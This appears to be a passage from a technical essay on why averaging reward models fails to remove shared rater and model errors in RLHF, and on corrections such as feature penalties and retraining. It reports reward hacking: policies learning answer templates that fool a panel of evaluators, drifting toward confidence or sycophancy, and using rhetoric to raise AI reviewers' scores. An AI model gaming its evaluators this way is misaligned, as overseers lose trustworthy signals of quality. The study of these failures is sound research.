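|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00σ² | 1.00σ² | 1.00σ² |
| 2 | 0.50σ² | 0.65σ² | 0.80σ² |
| 5 | 0.20σ² | 0.44σ² | 0.68σ² |
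| 10 | 0.10σ² | 0.37σ² | 0.64σ² |
| 100 | 0.01σ² | 0.31σ² | 0.60σ² |

As the number of reward models J grows, the variance of their average error falls toward ρσ² but not below it, where σ² is the error variance of each model and ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two. With ρ = 0.6, even an unlimited ensemble reduces variance less than 1.7 independent models would. This is consistent with Coste and colleagues' finding that adding a fifth member to an ensemble of four helped little.

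Each member's error has a part c that all members share and a part u that is unique to that member. Averaging J members divides the variance of u by J but leaves the variance of c unchanged, which creates the floor. In the example, c has a variance of 0.6σ² and u has a variance of 0.4σ². Averaging five members reduces the variance of u to 0.08σ², so the total is 0.68σ².

Measured correlations between models are high enough to limit what averaging can remove. Afrin and Shihab estimate that a panel of four public reward models was worth about 1.5 independent ones. Other studies measured panels of language models prompted to act as judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested ten, and *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping, combined 21 pairings of model and prompt.

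| Panel | Members | Average correlation of errors | Independent equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afrin and Shihab | 4 | about 0.56 (from the formula) | 1.5 |
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 | about 0.21 (from the formula) | 3.5 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

All nine judges in Kohli's test were wrong on the same 5.1% of the items. If their errors had been independent, this would be expected on less than one item in the whole test. In half of these shared mistakes, the judges saw a contradiction where there was none, so they tended to err in the same direction as well as on the same items. The panel of 21 still did better than any of its members, so a panel can help even when it is equivalent to only a few independent judges.

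The estimate for reward models is the least certain in the table because Afrin and Shihab measured the members' errors against the scores of another learned judge. If that judge is wrong about an answer, every member appears to be wrong by the same amount in the opposite direction, which inflates the correlation. They prove that independent noise in the judge has this effect. They also found that two possible judges correlated at 0.42 on school mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so the measured error depends heavily on which judge is used.

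### How far the winner is overrated

Because optimization looks for high scores, it tends to find answers that the ensemble overrates. If the ensemble's error has tails no heavier than a normal distribution with variance v, Afrin and Shihab show that the best of K answers is overrated on average by at most

√(2v · log K)

apart from any constant added to all answers to the prompt. The proof takes a few steps. The winner's error cannot exceed the largest of the K errors. For any positive number t, the expected largest error is at most (log K)/t + tv/2, and the choice of t that makes this expression smallest gives the bound. The loss in quality compared with the best answer available is at most twice as large.

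Averaging lowers v, and drawing more drafts raises K. If σ² is 1 and ρ is 0.6, the bound on overrating with 64 drafts is 2.9 for one reward model, 2.4 for an ensemble of five, and 2.2 for an unlimited number. The bound returns to 2.9 at about 450 drafts for five members and 1,024 for an unlimited number. This raises the KL divergence from 3.2 nats to 5.1 nats for five members and 5.9 for an unlimited number. When members share errors, averaging therefore delays a given amount of overrating but does not prevent it.

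These figures compare upper limits, so the actual overrating may be smaller. The bound is also hard to apply to reinforcement learning, where the policy changes in response to earlier scores. There, it holds only if the errors on the new answers still meet the bound's assumptions, and Afrin and Shihab warn that they may not when the policy trains against the ensemble.

Their test on mathematics problems shows that averaging can reduce inflated scores and still miss most of the correct answers. A small language model wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and five reward models scored them. Averaging all five scores considerably reduced how much the chosen solution was overrated. But 44 of the 120 test problems had a correct solution among the 32, and the average picked one for only 12 of them. Individual reward models did worse on average, by about 3 problems in 100, and no other way of combining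 the five was reliably better. The test was hard, since the language model solved only 3% of problems per attempt, and stronger reward models might do better.

### Why agreement cannot reveal a shared error

Reward models that have all learned the same wrong thing agree with each other, just as they should when they have all learned the right thing. Developers who use disagreement as a warning would therefore miss the errors the models share.

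Afrin and Shihab prove that nothing in the scores can separate these cases. Write each member's score as

score = quality + error

If we add any quantity h, which can vary from answer to answer, to an answer's quality and subtract it from every reward model's error, the scores don't change, and neither do the differences between the models' scores. The same scores are therefore consistent with the answer being better by h and with all the models overrating it by h.

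Suppose all five reward models in an ensemble score the confident version of an answer 0.405 higher than the cautious version. The confident version may be better by that amount, or the two may be equally good and all five models may have learned the same bias toward confidence. Any formula that uses only the models' scores, including the mean, the minimum and the disagreement penalty, gives the same result in both cases. Telling the two cases apart requires information from outside the ensemble or an assumption about how the errors arise.

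Disagreement measures the variance of the errors that belong to individual members. In the example with ρ = 0.6, its expected value is 0.32σ², while the shared error has a variance of 0.6σ² and contributes nothing to it. An ensemble with independent errors would disagree far more and be much safer to optimize. Afrin and Shihab describe an earlier study by Gleave and Irving, which found that disagreement was only weakly related to error and that using it to choose which examples to label worked no better than choosing at random.

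### Members agree about what persuades the raters

Whether reward models share a mistake usually depends on chance and on how similar their training was. But they share rater error because each model is meant to reproduce the raters' choices. If raters choose the confident version 60% of the time, the best fit for every model is to score that version 0.405 higher. Any deviation from 0.405 is model error, and averaging the models' scores brings the difference back toward that figure.

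Suppose the reward models in an ensemble score the confident version above the cautious one by an average of 0.405, with a standard deviation of 0.3 and independent variation between models. A single model then has about a 9% chance of preferring the cautious version. The mean of five models has a standard deviation of 0.13 and about a 0.1% chance of preferring the cautious version. Averaging makes the ensemble reflect the raters' preferences more accurately, so it also reproduces their bias toward confidence more reliably.

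Taking the minimum of the members' scores can do better than averaging them, but only to the extent that the members disagree. If all members give the cautious version the same score, the confident version's lead under the minimum is the smallest of the five leads, on average about 0.06. At an optimization strength of 10, a policy that starts with 10% confident answers then ends with about 16%, compared with 86.5% under the full lead. With plenty of data, the members would fit the raters more closely. If their leads varied by only 0.1, the smallest would be about 0.29 and the policy would reach 67%. The minimum would also reduce the lead of correct answers in the same way.

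An ensemble can therefore look more successful when researchers measure it against approval than against quality. Suppose that half the variance in each model's total error comes from rater error, which all the models share completely, and the other half comes from model error, which has a correlation of 0.2 between models. When error is measured against approval, averaging five models cuts its variance by 64%, almost as much as averaging three independent models would. When error is measured against quality, the overall correlation is 0.6, and averaging cuts the variance by only 32%. In their synthetic experiments, Coste and colleagues could detect only the larger improvement.

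Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that when developers average n reward models, the result of training approaches the ideal at a rate of 1/√n. By the variance formula, the error of an average shrinks at this rate only if the models' errors are uncorrelated. Monteiro Paes and colleagues also define the ideal reward as one that perfectly reflects users' preferences, so training that reached the ideal would still reflect users' susceptibilities.

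### Which differences between members could help

Changing the fine-tuning seed is the way to vary the reward models that takes the least compute, and it gave the smallest gain in the summarization experiment, 2 percentage points. Varying the pretraining gave nearly 5. Both change how a network generalizes from the comparisons, so they can reduce model error, including some of the error on answers unlike any in the data, but they don't change what the raters chose.

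Using models from different developers reduces shared errors further. In *SynthAVE*, errors had a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Even at the cross-family correlation, a panel of any size would be worth no more than three independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed does not eliminate shared errors. On one dataset, family made a clear difference, but the ten judges were still worth only 3.4 independent ones.

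Developers can also train each member on a different part of the comparisons. Eisenstein and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, who split their data in two, optimized against a reward model trained on one half and measured the result with a model trained on the other. The two scores diverged as the policy moved away from its starting point, which exposes errors specific to one half. But if the same kind of people labelled both halves, a taste they share appears in both. Coste and colleagues instead gave every member all of the comparisons, because reward models trained on fewer do worse.

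Training each reward model in an ensemble on a different group of raters could in principle reduce rater error, because the models would then have different targets. Movva and colleagues found that Reddit users and PRISM's raters reacted in opposite ways to definitive answers, which suggests that targets do differ. Two reward models, one trained on each dataset, would tend to cancel each other's preference when averaged. But the two groups were also discussing different things, so the contrast may come more from the topics than from the people. The InstructGPT reward models also generalized well to contractors whose ratings they were not trained on, which is evidence against differing targets. Neither ensemble experiment varied the raters, so the idea remains largely untested.

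The result would depend heavily on how the developer combines the members' scores. Suppose four members trained on hurried raters each score a confident wrong answer 0.405 above the correct one, while a fifth, trained on experts, scores the correct answer 1.10 higher. The mean still favours the wrong answer, by 0.10. The disagreement penalty would not change that ranking, because the members disagree equally about both answers. If each member's two scores are centred on zero, the minimum is −0.55 for the wrong answer and −0.20 for the correct one, so the expert-trained member's score makes the correct answer rank higher. Taking the minimum can therefore correct an error that only one member avoids, but it also lets one badly trained member rule out a good answer.

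Another option is to ask the raters different questions, such as whether an answer is accurate and whether its argument holds together. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, show with model evaluators that the choice of question affects what a policy learns. They trained policies on mathematics problems with the correct answer attached, then tested them with a random answer attached. A policy rewarded when the evaluator judged its answer correct learned to justify whatever answer it received. When the evaluator instead judged whether the solution led logically from the question to an answer, the policy mostly ignored the random answer and solved over 80% of the problems.

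People may make the same errors even when they are asked separate questions. An assertive tone still misled the crowdworkers whom Hosking and colleagues asked only to mark mistakes. A reward model trained on those workers' accuracy reports would have had some of the same weakness as one trained on overall ratings.

### A crowd of evaluators that was fooled together

Rentschler and Roberts also tested whether a varied panel can withstand long optimization. Their policy, a 4-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3, solved school mathematics problems. An evaluator read each solution and answered "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes". The reward did not use the true answers. When the policy acted as its own evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%.

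When training continued far beyond that point, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions had become formulaic, with the final answer repeated many times or described as the only logical conclusion. The researchers attribute these solutions' high rewards to acquiescence bias, a tendency to say yes.

They then averaged the rewards from four evaluators: the policy itself and frozen models from Meta, Hugging Face and Mistral. The reward became noticeably smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training, as it had before. The policy again learned templates that most of the evaluators accepted even though the solutions were wrong.

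When the reward averages the logarithms of the evaluators' probabilities, it is hard to get a high reward by winning over only a majority. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 99% and the fourth gives it 1%, the average is the same as if all four had given 31%. To keep raising the reward, the policy had to avoid a very low probability from any evaluator. The models came from four developers, but they evidently had enough in common for the policy to manage this.

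This evidence comes from models judging mathematics, and people might tire of such templates or recognize them as empty. But it shows that evaluators can share a tendency to reward assertion without sharing a set of labels, since the researchers had not fitted the four evaluators to a common set of comparisons. In their experiments, the collapse was largely prevented by information from outside the panel, when the evaluator was shown the true answer on as few as 1% of the prompts.

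## Corrections to the labels, the reward and the training loop

Comparing reward models' scores cannot reveal an error that all the models share, so developers need other information to correct it. They can decide that a feature should not count, collect new comparisons, give raters more help, or reward something other than human preference. New comparisons mainly reduce model error, while helping raters judge better reduces rater error. A penalty on a feature can offset either kind of error because it removes the feature's advantage, whether that came from the model or the raters.

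### Penalizing a known feature

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a fixed amount, λ, from the score of every answer that agrees with a user's false belief. They look for the smallest λ that stops training from making such agreement more common than in the base policy. The same calculation works for any feature that an answer either has or lacks.

Let p be the share of the base policy's answers that have the feature, and let m₁ and m₀ be the average values of exp(βr) among base answers with and without it. By the formula for the best policy, the penalty multiplies the weight of every answer with the feature by exp(−βλ). After training, the share of answers with the feature is therefore

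p m₁ exp(−βλ) / [p m₁ exp(−βλ) + (1 − p) m₀]

This equals p when m₁ exp(−βλ) = m₀, which gives

λ* = (1/β) log(m₁/m₀)

If m₁ is smaller than m₀, training already makes the feature less common, and no penalty is needed. In the example where raters prefer confident answers 60% of the time, m₁/m₀ is 1.5^β, so λ* is log 1.5, or 0.405, at every β. With this penalty, the share of confident answers stays at 10% instead of rising to 86.5% at β = 10.

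Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all policies that keep the feature at or below its base rate, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the unpenalized optimum. The penalty multiplies the probability of every answer with the feature by one factor and the probability of every other answer by another, so within each group the policy keeps everything else it learned from the reward.

When answers with the feature vary in score, the right penalty usually depends on β. Suppose the scores in both groups are normally distributed, with means μ₁ and μ₀ and variances s₁² and s₀². Then

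λ* = (μ₁ − μ₀) + β(s₁² − s₀²)/2

If the means differ by 0.405 and the variances are 1.2 and 1, the penalty should be about 0.5 at β = 1 but 1.4 at β = 10. A penalty that a developer chose in a test run with light optimization would therefore be much too small in a run with stronger optimization.

The penalty only holds a feature at its base rate, so if the base policy already agrees too often, the trained policy will too. The penalty can also remove useful information. If raters chose confident answers because those answers were more often correct, confidence was evidence of correctness for a reward model that could not check facts.

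Calculating λ* separately for each prompt takes too much computation at scale, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all prompts that contain a false belief. This penalty controls only the average rate of agreement across those prompts. Suppose a base policy agrees half the time on each of two prompts, and agreement has a lead of 0.8 on the first and no lead on the second. At β = 5, a shared penalty of 0.4 keeps average agreement at 50%, but agreement rises to 88% on the first prompt and falls to 12% on the second.

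The hardest part is detecting the feature. People often agree by implication or by choosing what to leave out, and a detector that misses such cases lets the policy avoid the penalty. In the confidence example, suppose the detector misses one confident answer in ten. At β = 10, those unpenalized answers grow from 1% of the total to about 37%, and the overall share of confident answers reaches 43%. Shapira and colleagues warn about this problem but have not tested their penalty in training. They cite an earlier experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-n.

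### Changing what the reward model responds to

Developers can also try to remove a feature's influence inside the reward model. Before it produces a score, a reward model represents the prompt and answer as a long list of numbers. Fein and colleagues calculate the average list for answers with a feature, such as hedging, and for matching answers without it. The difference between the two averages gives a direction. Their method, mechanistic reward shaping, subtracts the part of each new list that lies along this direction, and the output layer then calculates the score as usual. The method needs few labelled examples and no retraining.

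The method worked well for length and hedging. It made five reward models less likely to reject a correct answer because it was long or, in the oldest model, because it was short. It also reduced the penalty for hedging. Afterward, every model still scored direct answers higher when it could identify the correct one, and hedged answers higher when it could not. Removing the directions for length, hedging and answer position together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench2, a standard test of reward models, only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

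When the researchers used the length-corrected models to choose the best of 64 solutions to school mathematics problems, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. The gain is small, but it shows that the correction can still help when reward models choose among many solutions.

Removing a direction can also erase useful information. Fein and colleagues applied the method to labels that stated low, medium or high confidence. The correlation between the preferred label and correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.39 in one reward model but fell from 0.35 to 0.13 in another. Subtracting half as much left the second model's correlation unchanged.

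The method failed on sycophancy because making the reward models agree less with users' wrong suggestions also made them agree less with correct ones or caused other problems. Agreement with the user apparently lies along the same direction as information the models need to judge an answer.

Bharadwaj and colleagues changed the training data instead. They took comparisons in which neither answer had a given feature, rewrote the rejected answer to add it, and kept the other answer as the winner. Further training on these pairs teaches a reward model not to score an answer higher for jargon, for example. Across their five features, the rate at which reward models disagreed with the majority of human judges fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Most of the improvement came from vagueness, where disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points, and jargon, where it fell by 17.1.

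The reward models' disagreement with people about sycophancy rose from 40.6% to 44.4%. The models had already chosen sycophantic answers slightly less often than people did, and the new pairs widened that gap. Bharadwaj and colleagues call this overcorrection, which is accurate if the goal is to match people. But if people sometimes choose flattery over a better answer, a reward model that chooses flattery less often will disagree with them more and still judge quality better. Agreement with human votes measures how well a model matches its raters, so it cannot show whether a correction has reduced the effect of the raters' own errors.

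Labels can also train a reward model to ignore a feature. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) pairs two answers with a question that neither addresses and labels the pair a tie. If a reward model has learned to favour bullet points everywhere, these ties train it to give them no credit in an irrelevant answer. The method also creates pairs that differ mainly in one quality that should matter, so the model can learn to reward that quality instead.

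Other researchers test corrections by planting a flattering phrase in the training data. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026), a reward model designed to separate quality from features like this phrase lost only 1.7 points of accuracy on familiar kinds of data and 1.1 on unfamiliar ones. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports that its method was often the most accurate of those compared, including on flattering but wrong answers. Both results are encouraging, but a planted phrase is easier to isolate than flattery that raters rewarded in many forms.

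### When one correction makes another feature worse

Features tend to be correlated, so a penalty on one also changes others. In the earlier model of normally distributed features, subtracting c from the score for each unit of length changes average length by −βc × Var(length) and average confidence by −βc × Cov(length, confidence). If longer answers tend to sound less confident, with a correlation of −0.3, a penalty that shortens answers by one standard deviation on average also makes them sound 0.3 standard deviations more confident, even if the reward model gives confidence no weight.

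In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in actual training. They trained Llama 3.2 3B against a public reward model, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points of reward for every 100 tokens in an answer, with four runs at each setting.

| | No length penalty | Strongest length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence (0 to 1) | 0.80 | 0.84 |
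| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

Stated confidence also became a worse guide to which answers were correct. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, and sycophancy did not change significantly. Training without the penalty had left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the changes.

Lamparth and colleagues conclude that optimization shifted from increasing length to increasing confidence. Hedging takes words, so a length penalty discourages it. But confidence rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, and greater confidence does not by itself make an answer wrong. The shorter answers may have left out reasoning the model needed, which would explain the fall in accuracy without any new preference for confidence.

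Developers usually check a correction by testing the reward model on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated on such a set can show whether training will succeed, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. They construct four starting policies for which all such scores are the same. After training, one policy simply improves, one improves while another unwanted feature changes, one swaps features without improving, and one gets worse.

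In a re-test, a published length correction cut the average correlation between reward and length across all prompts from 0.32 to 0.04. But best-of-n compares answers to the same prompt, and in those comparisons the four newer reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction. Three of them had a stronger length bias than before. With one reward model, accuracy on mathematics problems fell by 3.6 points.

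Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections and found none with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without shifting it elsewhere. Twelve reported better results from optimized outputs but did not report what happened to other unwanted features. They recommend optimizing at least two different starting policies against the corrected reward, then measuring length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness in the outputs, although this test would not detect changes in features that nobody measured.

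### Retraining on fresh comparisons

If optimization has produced answers unlike those that raters compared, developers can ask people to compare the new answers. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, explains that a reward model trained on an early policy's outputs has few high-scoring answers to learn from and becomes less reliable as the policy improves. Several projects have therefore alternated between collecting labels, retraining the reward model and training the policy. The survey calls this approach effective but expensive and slow.

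In the four-round experiment by Wolf and colleagues, training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far gave higher gold rewards than training only on the newest comparisons or on a fixed-size sample from all rounds, particularly at KL divergences between 50 and 200 nats. Averaging the reward models from successive rounds did no better than using the latest one. Even in the fourth round, the proxy's distribution of scores moved away from the gold model's when the KL divergence became large.

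These comparisons came from a gold reward model, so the experiment shows only that retraining reduces model error. New human comparisons would also lower the scores of answers that raters had begun to dislike, but they would confirm the scores of wrong answers that still persuaded raters.

Repeated rounds can even strengthen a persuasive feature. Suppose each round starts from the previous round's policy and measures its KL penalty from there. With an accurate reward model, the odds of a confident answer rise by a factor of 1.5^10 in each round at β = 10. Two rounds then have the same effect as one round at β = 20, and 99.7% of answers sound confident. If the second round restarts from the base policy, the share stays at 86.5%. Developers therefore have another reason to restart each round from the base policy, besides the one Wolf and colleagues found.

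Once nearly every answer has a feature, new comparisons contain little information about it. If 99.7% of answers sound confident, only about 6 in 1,000 random pairs contrast a confident answer with a cautious one, compared with 180 in 1,000 under the base policy. Developers who want raters to reconsider the feature may have to write cautious versions of answers. Gao and colleagues' formula for repeated rounds, discussed earlier, cannot account for this because it describes only the gold reward.

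### Better-informed and independent raters

More time, search tools and expert knowledge can help raters avoid errors in the first place. Even a partial improvement could have a large effect after optimization. If fact-checking reduced raters' preference for confident answers from 60% to 52%, training at β = 10 would raise the share of confident answers from 10% to about 20%, rather than to 86.5%.

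Checking a small sample achieves much less if developers add it to the rest of the data. Suppose careful checking removes the preference, but raters check only a tenth of the comparisons. The overall preference then falls from 60% to 59%, and the share of confident answers still reaches 81%. Developers would get more from the checked comparisons by using them to estimate how much the other raters overvalue confidence, and then setting a penalty.

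Helping raters also has limits. The evaluators hired by Wen and colleagues could search the passage, yet after the model was trained they accepted most of its wrong answers to reading questions. They had only three minutes for each question, so the result shows that access to the evidence is not enough without time to use it, but not what they would have accepted with an hour.

Using raters who didn't write the prompts could also greatly reduce bias toward agreement, if Shapira and colleagues are right that this bias is strongest when people judge answers to their own prompts.

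Suppose raters choose the answer that agrees with a user's misconception 80% of the time when they share it and 30% of the time when they don't. A reward model trained on the choices of users who hold the misconception scores agreement 1.39 higher than correction. If independent raters choose instead, and only 20% of them share the misconception, they choose agreement 40% of the time overall, so the reward model scores correction 0.41 higher than agreement.

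Independent raters help less when most people share a misconception, or when the raters themselves like a reply for sounding supportive. They also cannot always tell what the user wanted. To test the conjecture directly, researchers could have strangers and the people who wrote the prompts judge the same answers, then train a reward model on each group's choices.

### Replacing human preference

Where software can check an answer, developers can reward correctness directly by running a program's tests, comparing a final answer with the known one or verifying a proof. Sounding convincing does not increase this reward. Confident answers can still become more common if correct answers already tend to sound more confident than wrong ones. For example, if 14% of the base policy's correct answers and 6% of its wrong ones sound confident, a reward for correctness alone can raise the share of confident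 answers to at most 14%.

Rewarding answers that pass a check works only if the check is good enough. Shapira and colleagues treat a bias in this kind of reward as a specification mistake, and the two-test rule used by Wen and colleagues is an example. Checking only the final answer also gives the policy no incentive to write a misleading explanation, but no incentive to write a good one either.

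Much of what people ask an assistant has no such check, and learned rewards remain common for those requests. In 2026, Fein and colleagues described RLHF as still popular, and Lamparth and colleagues call it the primary way to shape behaviour that nobody can verify. OpenAI's 2025 account of the GPT-4o update also lists users' approval among the reward signals. These sources show that learned preferences still matter in current training, but not how much of that training depends on human comparisons and how much on labels from other models.

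Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for feedback from explicit rules or from models, since such feedback need not inherit the raters' biases. But model judges have biases too. In the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, they chose sycophantic answers more often than people did. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rhetoric also sways model judges when they review scientific papers.

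The researchers had two language models rewrite each of 120 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, without changing its methods or results. Each rewrite strengthened or weakened one aspect of the presentation. Five AI reviewers then rated the papers on the conference's scale, where 6 means acceptable. The table gives the average change from the original paper's rating, across all reviewers, both rewriting models and two sets of reviewing instructions.

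| Aspect of presentation | Strengthened | Weakened |
|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on favourable evidence | +0.29 | −0.30 |
| Assertive claims of novelty | +0.19 | −0.35 |
| Broad claims about scope | +0.14 | −0.29 |
| Prominence of the contributions | +0.19 | +0.05 |
| Formal technical language | +0.14 | +0.03 |
| Complex vocabulary and sentences | +0.02 | +0.01 |

Emphasizing the evidence instead of playing it down raised the chance of a rating of 6 or more by 13 percentage points, and claiming novelty assertively raised it by 12. The reviewers changed their ratings of soundness and contribution more than their ratings of presentation, so they apparently took confident framing as a sign of better science.

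Telling the reviewers to ignore rhetoric did not solve the problem. One set of instructions told them to require concrete evidence for high ratings and not to reward presentation unless it changed the scientific assessment. These instructions lowered ratings by 1.36 points on average, but the rating gap between strong and weak emphasis on evidence widened from 0.46 points under the ordinary instructions to 0.72. Li and colleagues found no consistent change across the aspects they tested.

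Some of these effects may be legitimate. The rewriting models could change captions, tables and the interpretation of results, and a paper that claims a narrower scope differs in substance from one that claims a broader scope. Only AI reviewers read the rewritten papers, so the study cannot show whether the rewrites would have swayed human reviewers less.

The study also did not train a policy against the reviewers. When one rewriting model strengthened all six aspects at once, ratings rose by 0.38 points on average. With the other model, ratings barely changed, and Claude Sonnet 5 rated that model's versions lower than the originals. Repeated rewriting brought diminishing returns. But the rewriting models were following instructions, and nobody selected their drafts by score. For evidence, novelty and scope, the stronger version scored higher on average for more than 100 of the 120 papers,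 and a policy trained on these ratings could amplify this consistent advantage.
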